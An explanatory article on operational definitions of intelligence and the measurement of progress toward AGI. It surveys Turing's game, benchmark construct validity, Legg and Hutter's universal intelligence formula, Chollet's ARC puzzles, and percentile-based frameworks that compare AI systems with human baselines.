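# Operational definitions of intelligence and the measurement of progress toward AGI

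## Operational definitions and the two kinds of measure

An operational definition fixes the meaning of a term by stating the procedure that measures it. Antoine Lavoisier defined a chemical element this way, as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want a similar definition of intelligence, because two people who disagree about whether a program is intelligent may mean different things by the word. They mainly want it to judge whether a new system or technique is progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability.

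The term "operational definition" comes from physics. At Harvard, Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down. He had to devise new gauges and, with them, decide what "pressure" meant where no instrument had ever worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he concluded in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". For him, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light to the moon were strictly two concepts. If the two methods gave the same figures wherever both could be used, that was only a practical reason to keep one name.

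The psychologist Edwin Boring had already taken this step for intelligence in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He started from what testers observe. When a very large group of people takes a test, their scores differ widely. When they take it again, the scores hardly change, and when they take a different test, the differences between them are approximately the same. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He called this a narrow definition and defended it only as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. His method for extending it was to correlate people's results on an intelligence test with their results in some other ability. The closer the correlation, the more that ability depends on whatever the tests measure.

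Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), did something comparable for machines. He argued that using the ordinary meaning of the words to answer "Can machines think?" would absurdly reduce the question to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the measure is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

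That forecast has a time limit, a pass mark and an approximate date. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on whether the forecast came true, and they can repeat the test on later machines and compare the results.

### Exact and wrong

A procedure can also be clear and still measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the extreme example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. A stopwatch can measure this exactly, but nobody means this by "intelligence". Chen borrows four requirements for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the existing concept, exactness, fruitfulness for further science, and simplicity. The sprint definition would fail on similarity even if it did well on the other three.

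Real mismatches are harder to spot. Turing pointed out one in his own game. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and lose as a result. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Winning is therefore considerably stronger evidence that a machine thinks than losing is evidence that it doesn't.

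Boring noted that some competent surgeons in the United States Army rated low in the intelligence tests. Army psychologists had also found that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed people who took it to mean that the average adult thought like a fourteen-year-old. Boring blamed the phrase "mental age". The tests measured one capacity, which stops growing in adolescence, but the phrase seemed to cover the whole mind, including skill and knowledge that presumably accumulate throughout adult life.

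Psychologists discuss such problems as questions of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) explains that a construct, such as anxiety or intelligence, is something nobody can observe directly and researchers infer from patterns in behaviour. The paper distinguishes validity from reliability, the consistency of the scores. A test must be reliable to be valid, but the stopwatch example shows that reliability is not enough.

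If a procedure is the whole meaning of a word, as in Bridgman's strict version, then the procedure is correct by definition and the question of its validity cannot arise. Later psychologists avoided this problem by treating operational definitions as provisional tools that specify which observations count as signs of the thing for now, while allowing that the thing may turn out to be more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this looser reading as the one that lasted in psychology. Measurement in AI needs it too, because under the strict version every test with "reasoning" in its title would measure reasoning by definition.

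### Where the term AGI comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between military powers. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human intelligence, such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious or to resemble the brain in design. His definition combines criteria about a machine's internal properties (complexity and speed) with a criterion about what it can do (its usability in these operations).

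The term spread by another route. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. In both accounts, Legg came up with the phrase independently of Gubrud. Goertzel liked its echo of the "g factor", the psychologists' term for whatever people's results on different mental tests have in common. He conceded that "general" is problematic, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence"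 means.

The term "AGI" caught on partly as a protest against narrower AI projects. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, recalls frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but did nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone with more limited aims, and points out that some of that limited work later helped advance the field. People who use the term still define it differently. The definition in OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, while a test often attributed to Steve Wozniak requires making a pot of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Anyone who wants to measure progress has to choose among these definitions first.

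### Models, training and benchmarks

Many of the systems that researchers now test are built around a large language model, a program that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have billions of parameters and possibly trillions, according to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. These parameters are set during training. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. This process repeats across an enormous quantity of text. The average error of the predictions is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

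Parameters normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes between an input and its output, and they differ with every input. Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a model. According to figures that Kearns takes from the research group Epoch AI, the compute for training language models rose tenfold about every five years until 2017, when the Transformer design behind practically all of today's language models appeared. Since then, it has risen tenfold about every 1.2 years.

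A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) identify its phenomenon of interest as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving short answers to the word problems, and its metric as an exact match with the correct answer. Researchers then use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon.

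The chain can fail at any step. A model may have seen the questions during training and memorised the answers, a problem known as contamination. Kearns cites several experiments that found that changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically, which should not happen if the scores reflect arithmetic. The questions may also be a skewed sample. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on AIME would therefore not predict how a model copes with larger numbers.

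Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were of a contested concept. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These findings suggest that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The figures are rough, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well, and benchmarks published after 2024 may be better.

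### External and internal measures

A GSM8K score is an external measure because it depends only on a system's answers, not on how the system produces them. Burnell and colleagues deliberately adopt the same principle in their own proposal, which concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how. The advantage is that people and machines of any design can take the same test.

One drawback is that the score reflects everything that helped to produce the answer. Researchers usually test a model with a harness, the instructions, tools and software around it, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because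 people will use the whole system.

An internal measure is a quantity computed from a system's own probabilities, activations or training process. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes several, including the entropy of the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible tokens. A toy model that knows four words has maximum entropy when it gives each a probability of 25%, and dividing by that maximum gives a value of 1. If it gives 97% to "river" and 1% to each of the others, the value drops to about 0.12. The paper proposes tracking this value as the model receives more of a text and recording the lowest point.

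Researchers can compute a model's confidence in its answers without an answer key. This makes the measure easy to use, but confidence can be high even when an answer is wrong. Internal measures also require access to the model's workings, which outsiders often lack.

The boundary between the two kinds of measure is not sharp, and loss is hard to classify. The toy model gave "river" a probability of 97%, so if the text continues with that word, the loss is only about 0.03 on the usual logarithmic scale. If the text continues with one of the other words, the loss is about 4.6. The model's entropy is 0.12 in both cases, because entropy depends only on the prediction. Loss also depends on the text, which someone outside the model chose, much as a benchmark score depends on someone's choice of questions. It makes sense to group loss with the internal measures, because computing it requires the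 model's probabilities and not just its answers, but a loss figure means little unless one knows which text produced it.

### Three separate questions

People use such measures to judge how capable a system is, how much a particular change to it added, and how far off AGI still is. They can easily read a single number as an answer to all three questions. In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety published "AGI scores" for existing models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 57% (Fortune, 2026). The score describes GPT-5's performance across ten cognitive domains. It does not show which of OpenAI's design decisions contributed to it, or mean that 57% of the work toward AGI was done.

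In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant answers 60 of the 100 questions in a mathematics benchmark in January and 80 in June. Between the two tests, the engineers added a memory component and trained the model with four times as much compute. The company announces that memory has brought it 20 points closer to AGI.

How able is the assistant? It gets 80 out of 100 on these questions with this harness, and that much is sound.

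To measure what the memory component added, the engineers switch it off and run the June version again, which now scores 77. Memory therefore adds 3 points to this system, and the other 17 came from the extra compute or from something else that changed between the two dates. The component's contribution also depends on the rest of the system, so it might have added 10 points to the weaker January version, or none.

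Suppose the company defines AGI as matching the median adult in ten abilities, including mathematics, and the median adult scores 50 on this benchmark. Then the assistant had already met the mathematics requirement in January, and the 20 points it has gained since have not increased the number of abilities in which it matches the median adult. The other nine abilities have not been tested, so that number could be anywhere from one to ten.

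## Choosing which definition of intelligence to measure

The company in that example defined AGI as matching the median adult in ten abilities. If it had defined AGI as working the way a brain works, or as learning new things quickly, it could have learned very little about its progress from the mathematics scores. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, calls this kind of choice a working definition. He explains that a working definition states what a particular researcher means to build, and therefore what will count as progress for that project, whereas a dictionary definition summarises how people already use a word.

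### Five ways to resemble a mind

Wang sorts working definitions of intelligence by what a machine must have in common with a person. He describes both machine and person as a stream of inputs, a series of internal states and a stream of outputs.

The most demanding definition requires all three to match. Wang calls this Structure-AI, and brain-modelling projects pursue it. Ordinary artificial neural networks don't qualify, because their designers took inspiration from the brain without trying to reproduce it. Researchers would measure similarity to the brain, though they disagree about which of its features matter. Wang objects that an engineer can reasonably aim for flight or for birdlike flight, but anyone who confuses the two will reject many good aircraft.

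Under Behaviour-AI, a machine is intelligent if it responds as a person would, whatever its internal states. Turing's imitation game measures this. Wang shares Turing's worry that an intelligent machine could fail the test, since human behaviour depends not only on intelligence but also on human bodies and cultures, which the machine would lack.

Capability-AI requires even less. The machine has to produce good solutions to particular problems, and its success is measured by a benchmark score or a win against a champion. It is hard to say which problems need intelligence. If every problem does, then all software is AI. If only the problems that machines cannot yet solve do, then each success removes a problem from the list, hence the old complaint that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

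Under Function-AI, an evaluator can check a system for mental functions such as reasoning, planning and learning, one at a time. Many textbooks are organized by function. Wang worries that researchers who develop each function separately make incompatible assumptions and then can't fit the parts together.

Finally, in Principle-AI, researchers look for one general rule that relates all of a system's experience to all of its actions. The rule is usually some form of rationality, and they measure how closely the system follows it. Critics have called this "physics envy" because the mind may be too irregular for any such rule.

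Wang thinks these definitions lead to different results. Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because people's behaviour also depends on their bodies and their past. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that it makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more intelligent if their builders understood intelligence very differently. The philosophy of probability offers a precedent. Chen recounts how Carnap traced disputes over the word "probability" to two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and found no broader concept that covered both.

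Wang's conclusion is too strong. A person judging progress can apply one definition to both systems, regardless of what their builders intended, and the comparison is sound as long as that person states the definition with the result. In practice, most of the evidence will be task scores. Wang observes that nearly all the schools test their systems on tasks, though they disagree about which tasks to use and what the scores mean.

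### A formula for every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is an ambitious attempt to turn a definition of intelligence into a numerical measure. It starts from a sentence that condenses about 70 earlier definitions: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a more capable agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

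Their formula adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the score, which they call universal intelligence, and π is the agent. Σ means "add up". E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules, possibly including chance, and whose rewards never total more than 1. The coin game would belong to E if its prizes shrank fast enough from round to round. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

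K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

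A simplified version with only three environments shows the effect. If their complexities are 2, 4 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others, so it scores about 0.001. A simple learner earns 0.6 in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the last, so it scores 0.15 + 0.025, or 0.175. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards so far.

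Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. They argue that if simple explanations deserve more belief, a test should reward agents for acting on that assumption.

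*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the toy version gives the 10-bit environment only 1/256 the weight of the 2-bit one, and a person whose work resembles the 10-bit environment might reasonably want the opposite weighting.

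### Approximating a number that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, partly because it is an infinite sum and partly because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these never finish running, and there is no general method for determining which ones.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, got round this by generating programs at random and using each one as an environment. Every additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the sample needs no separate weighting. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The programs were in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which the researchers added an instruction that produces randomness. They threw out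 any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond in a single round, and they ran the rest twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

They tested several learning programs this way, mostly with 10,000 sampled environments each. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the programs ranked as they expected. MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its surroundings and plans ahead, came first. Three variants of a standard method called Q-learning came next, followed by a program that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. The random agent came last. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. The ranking can therefore change with the amount of practice an agent gets, even under a definition intended to be universal.

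A ranking that matches the testers' expectations is only mild evidence that the test measures intelligence. Legg and Veness also mention a related test by another group, based on small, randomly generated environments, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. That is plausible, but the result also shows that a test can follow from a respectable theory and still rate an adult no higher than a very basic program. In Carnap's terms, such a test does well on exactness but badly on similarity.

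A deeper problem with the formula is that K depends on the choice of computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and switching machines can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator between the two. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because the limit is the same for every string, however long. But K is an exponent in the formula, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

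*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses extreme cases to show how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. One case involves AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same reference machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, one can define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. One can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. When the test uses that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The paper also proves that for any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

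Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, which is a reason not to choose them, but they could point to no accepted account of which machines are natural. One mathematician's attempt to derive the natural ones had failed. The ranking by Legg and Veness hardly changed when they altered details of BF, such as the number of symbols it can store, but they tried only one language. Anyone who reports a universal intelligence score therefore has to name the reference machine, just as they would name the benchmark for a benchmark score. The formula is still useful as a precise statement of an ideal, and it explains why a chess champion that can do nothing else should rank low, but it offers little help in comparing two language models.

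### Skill, and the learning behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives up on a universal scale of intelligence. He argues that tasks relevant to people are the only ones that allow a meaningful assessment at present. His main objection is to treating skill as the measure of intelligence, because developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program may play well without that ability.

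He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. For a single task, the formula comes down to this:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of a solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both as fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. The full formula averages over the system's possible courses of training and all the tasks in the range, weighting each task by how much people value it.

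The least familiar term, generalisation difficulty, measures how far a solution that works after training has to differ from the simplest one that would have worked during training. Chollet gives the example of a program that learns to label points on a line from two training points, −0.75, which is "false", and 0.15, which is "true". The simple rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails on a later point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that had stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. If the simplest rule from training always works afterwards, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the program gets no credit for intelligence.

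Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on the same task, so a benchmark would give them the same score. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8. The second needs experience of 1.5 because it has to see the same information several times before learning it, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.5), or 0.25.

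These quantities are defined in terms of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can compute them exactly either. In practice, Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors by fixing a level of skill that both can reach and seeing which reaches it with less experience. He designed ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles, along these lines. The advice is awkward to apply to language models because their experience includes an enormous amount of training text, and an outsider would have to know what was in it.

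Wang reaches a similar position with a shorter argument. He writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that score grows. He calls the score skill, and the rate is closer to what he thinks people mean by intelligence. He points out that IQ began as mental age divided by actual age, which is roughly a rate. Among people, a high score is a fair guide to a high rate because everyone starts from about the same level. Machines start from very different levels, so one can't infer a machine's rate from its current score without also knowing where it began.

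Suppose one system scores 90 on a test both before and after ten weeks of practice, while another rises from 20 to 60. The first is 30 points ahead in skill, but the second is ahead in rate of growth, with an average gain of 4 points a week against none. At that pace the second would catch up in another seven and a half weeks, but its growth may slow. Wang says that today's machine learning typically improves for a time and then levels off, whereas a truly adaptive system would go on improving, and ten weeks of results may not be enough to distinguish the two.

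The comparison is also unfair to a system that starts at 90 out of 100, because it can gain only 10 points and so could never appear to learn quickly. A fairer trial would give both systems a task that is new to them. The result also depends on whether growth is measured against time or practice. If a third system climbed from 20 to 60 in the same ten weeks with a tenth of the practice problems, its growth per week would be no better, but it would be far more efficient by Chollet's definition.

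A measure of growth must also specify which system is growing. The assistant in the earlier example improved between January and June, but its engineers changed it during that time. With its parameters fixed, the January version might have stayed at 60 forever. Chollet makes the same distinction by treating the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product.

### The case for counting success

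A good objection is that the system that scores 90 is more useful to someone who only needs the work done than the one that has improved to 60, and it may stay that way. Aguilera Briones (2026) sets out the general argument in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. If a system produces expert-quality work across a wide range of paid occupations, insisting on some further quality looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". Chollet concedes part of this, since he considers performance on a task the right measure when that task is all one wants. A rate of growth is also only a difference between task scores, and Wang accepts that any test of learning has to use concrete problems.

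The weak point of the argument is that whoever makes the claim often chooses the tasks. If a company picks them after seeing what its model does well, success is little evidence of ability on anything else. A high score is harder to explain without some ability to generalise when outsiders pick a broad set of tasks that neither the model nor its developers could have prepared for. Task success therefore deserves more weight than Wang gives it when the tasks are varied and unfamiliar. When they are not, a rate of growth is worth measuring separately.

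*Levels of AGI*, a framework that a Google DeepMind team including Legg published in 2023, measures intelligence by task success but tries to account for breadth by grading performance and generality separately. The performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent, Expert and Virtuoso (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and Superhuman. A system can earn each level in a narrow area or in general. To be a Competent AGI, it must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the framework counts learning new skills among those tasks. A model that programs at the 95th percentile but falls below the median on six out of ten kinds of task would be an Expert at programming but only an Emerging AGI.

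The framework assigns levels by how well a system performs, regardless of whether it resembles a brain, understands anything or was expensive to train. It grades autonomy on a separate scale. Two systems that perform equally well get the same level even if one has memorised what the other works out, unless some of the tasks expose the difference. Because the framework has more than one threshold, it can register progress well before anyone would speak of AGI. Its main shortcoming, as Aguilera Briones points out, is that it describes what a suitable set of benchmarks would have to be like without supplying one, so two careful evaluators could place the same model at different levels.

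### "Yes" and "no" for the same system

Aguilera Briones shows the effect of leaving the definition of intelligence unstated. He takes the common argument that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and evaluates it under several definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

If AGI means outperforming people on tasks, AI systems have reached it, provided one accepts the tasks as broad enough. If it means matching a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities, as in the "AGI score" from Hendrycks's team, they have not, because they were very poor at storing long-term memories when tested. Both definitions compare the same systems with the same kind of person, but they differ in whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, the question can't be answered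 without evidence that the systems can replace workers on a large scale. *Levels of AGI* placed the models it rated at the Emerging level. Some critics refuse to say whether any system has reached AGI, because they think any definition of intelligence expresses a view about which abilities are worth having.

More test results will not settle this kind of disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every score. But results can quickly change the answer under a single definition. The answer under Chollet's definition was "no" in the paper partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

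Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, worded the claim and did the scoring himself, so his grades for each definition need an independent check. The conflict between "yes" and "no" doesn't depend on those grades, since it follows from what the definitions require. He recommends that anyone who announces AGI should first state the tasks, the comparison group, whether the system has to act on its own initiative, and who may change the rule later, and should also disclose who gains from a "yes". For measuring progress, the most useful part of this is fixing the definition before the results come in, so that it can't be chosen to fit them.

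The table applies the definitions to GPT-6.2 Astra. Where an answer depends on a condition, the last column gives the reason.

| What the definition requires | Does GPT-6.2 Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Working like a brain | No | It is an artificial neural network, and nobody designed it to reproduce a brain's internal states |
| Passing for a person in Turing's game | Only a trial can tell | The measure is how often interrogators identify the machine |
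| Outperforming educated adults on many tasks | Yes, if the tasks count as broad enough | The answer depends on who chooses the tasks |
| Matching an educated adult in all ten abilities | Only if no ability lags behind | A single serious weakness is enough for a "no" |
| A high universal intelligence score | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score exactly, and the definition sets no pass mark |
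| Acquiring new skills efficiently | Encouraging but incomplete | It scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that figure doesn't count the knowledge and training behind it |
| Continuing to improve with experience | No, if its parameters stay fixed in use | A memory that carries over between tasks could change the answer |
| Reaching Competent AGI in *Levels of AGI* | Only if it reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | The framework comes without a fixed set of tests |

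## Testing cognitive abilities and comparing them with people's

*Levels of AGI* did not include a set of tests. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published a procedure for building one. An evaluator divides cognition into faculties, writes tasks for each, gives the tasks to the system and a sample of people, and calculates the share of those people the system outperforms.

### Tasks, people and percentiles

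The framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The list comes from research on people. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise it because some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with LiDAR, which uses lasers to measure distance.

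Each task should target one ability, so that a low score reveals a particular weakness. The tasks should be held out, meaning that they are unpublished and developers can't train on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability.

It is hard to test one ability in isolation when a system has tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, a correct answer shows only that it can search. If the evaluator turns search off, the test measures memory, but in a version of the system that few people use. Burnell and colleagues leave this decision to the designer of each test, but they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools, instructions and response format as the system.

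The proposed human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The sample is meant to capture the full range of human ability, but it is restricted to this group because many real-world tasks also depend on knowledge that people usually gain at school and as adults.

The result is a profile of percentiles. For example, if 310 of 1,000 adults score lower than the system on the attention tasks, it is at the 31st percentile in attention. Even if it is at the 82nd percentile in reasoning and the 64th in memory, it has a significant weakness in attention and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties has no such weakness, but few people could meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be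 above the median in all ten. The true share is larger because human abilities correlate, but it is still far below half.

Every percentile also needs a margin of error. A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly has a margin of about 10 points either way from chance alone, so if the median adult scores 55, the system could be on either side of the median. Burnell and colleagues also include uncertainty from badly written tasks and from tasks that fail to isolate the faculty, which is harder to quantify.

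The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. Good tasks were scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so Google offered $200,000 for new ones in a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues explained at the launch that entrants had a month to build benchmarks and try them out on leading AI models. The results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech, a website about app-building tools, one of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to a benchmark called GAUGE, which people in the Kaggle community dismissed as "blatant AI slop". The complaint doesn't settle whether GAUGE is valid, because a benchmark written with AI could still be valid. The contest asked for benchmarks, but a profile also requires a representative sample of adults to take them.

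### The ten-ability AGI Score

Five months earlier, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had scored real models on ten abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by analysing how test results rise and fall together across large numbers of people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The last column of the table gives the closest faculty in the DeepMind framework, based on the descriptions.

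| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Closest DeepMind faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Memory |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Perception and generation |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Reasoning |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Memory and attention |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Memory |
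| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Perception |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | None |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. GPT-5's most striking score is a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as the gist of a story or a user's correction. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models, so the 57% is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

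The table has no separate row for metacognition. It does have one for speed, which is not among DeepMind's ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed toward their AGI Score, so a company could raise its model's score by buying faster chips.

The comparison with people is a more serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that many educated people can do and let anyone judge by hand whether an AI can do them. They do not place the AI within a measured distribution of human scores. Burnell and colleagues cite this approach as an example of existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

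Human test items also may not measure the same thing in a machine. A psychologist can estimate a person's memory from a short test because people's scores on it correlate with their performance on many other tasks that depend on memory. Those correlations might not hold for language models. GPT-5, for example, scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and zero in storing new memories, a profile that would indicate a medical condition in a person. Evaluators therefore need several different tasks for each ability, and they need to check whether AI systems' results on those tasks correlate, as psychologists have done with people.

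### Puzzles that should require learning

Both of these schemes test a lot of stored knowledge. ARC-AGI, the series of puzzles that Chollet began in 2019, is meant instead to test the efficient learning that he calls intelligence. In each of the original puzzles, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, explains that the puzzles need only "core knowledge", which people are born with or acquire very early. They contain no English, for example, because text would favour anyone who has read a lot of it. The rules are new to the test taker, so memorised answers should not help.

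ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. For ARC-AGI-2, they had between two and ten people attempt each task and confirmed that people could solve all of them without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report. AI systems score low on a new version partly because the tasks are selected this way, so the scores show that there is a gap but not how large it is across cognition as a whole.

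The gap on ARC-AGI-2 closed quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. According to ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November. Cheaper systems also caught up in ARC Prize's annual contest, where entries must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Scores this high leave little room to separate the best systems, a condition known as saturation.

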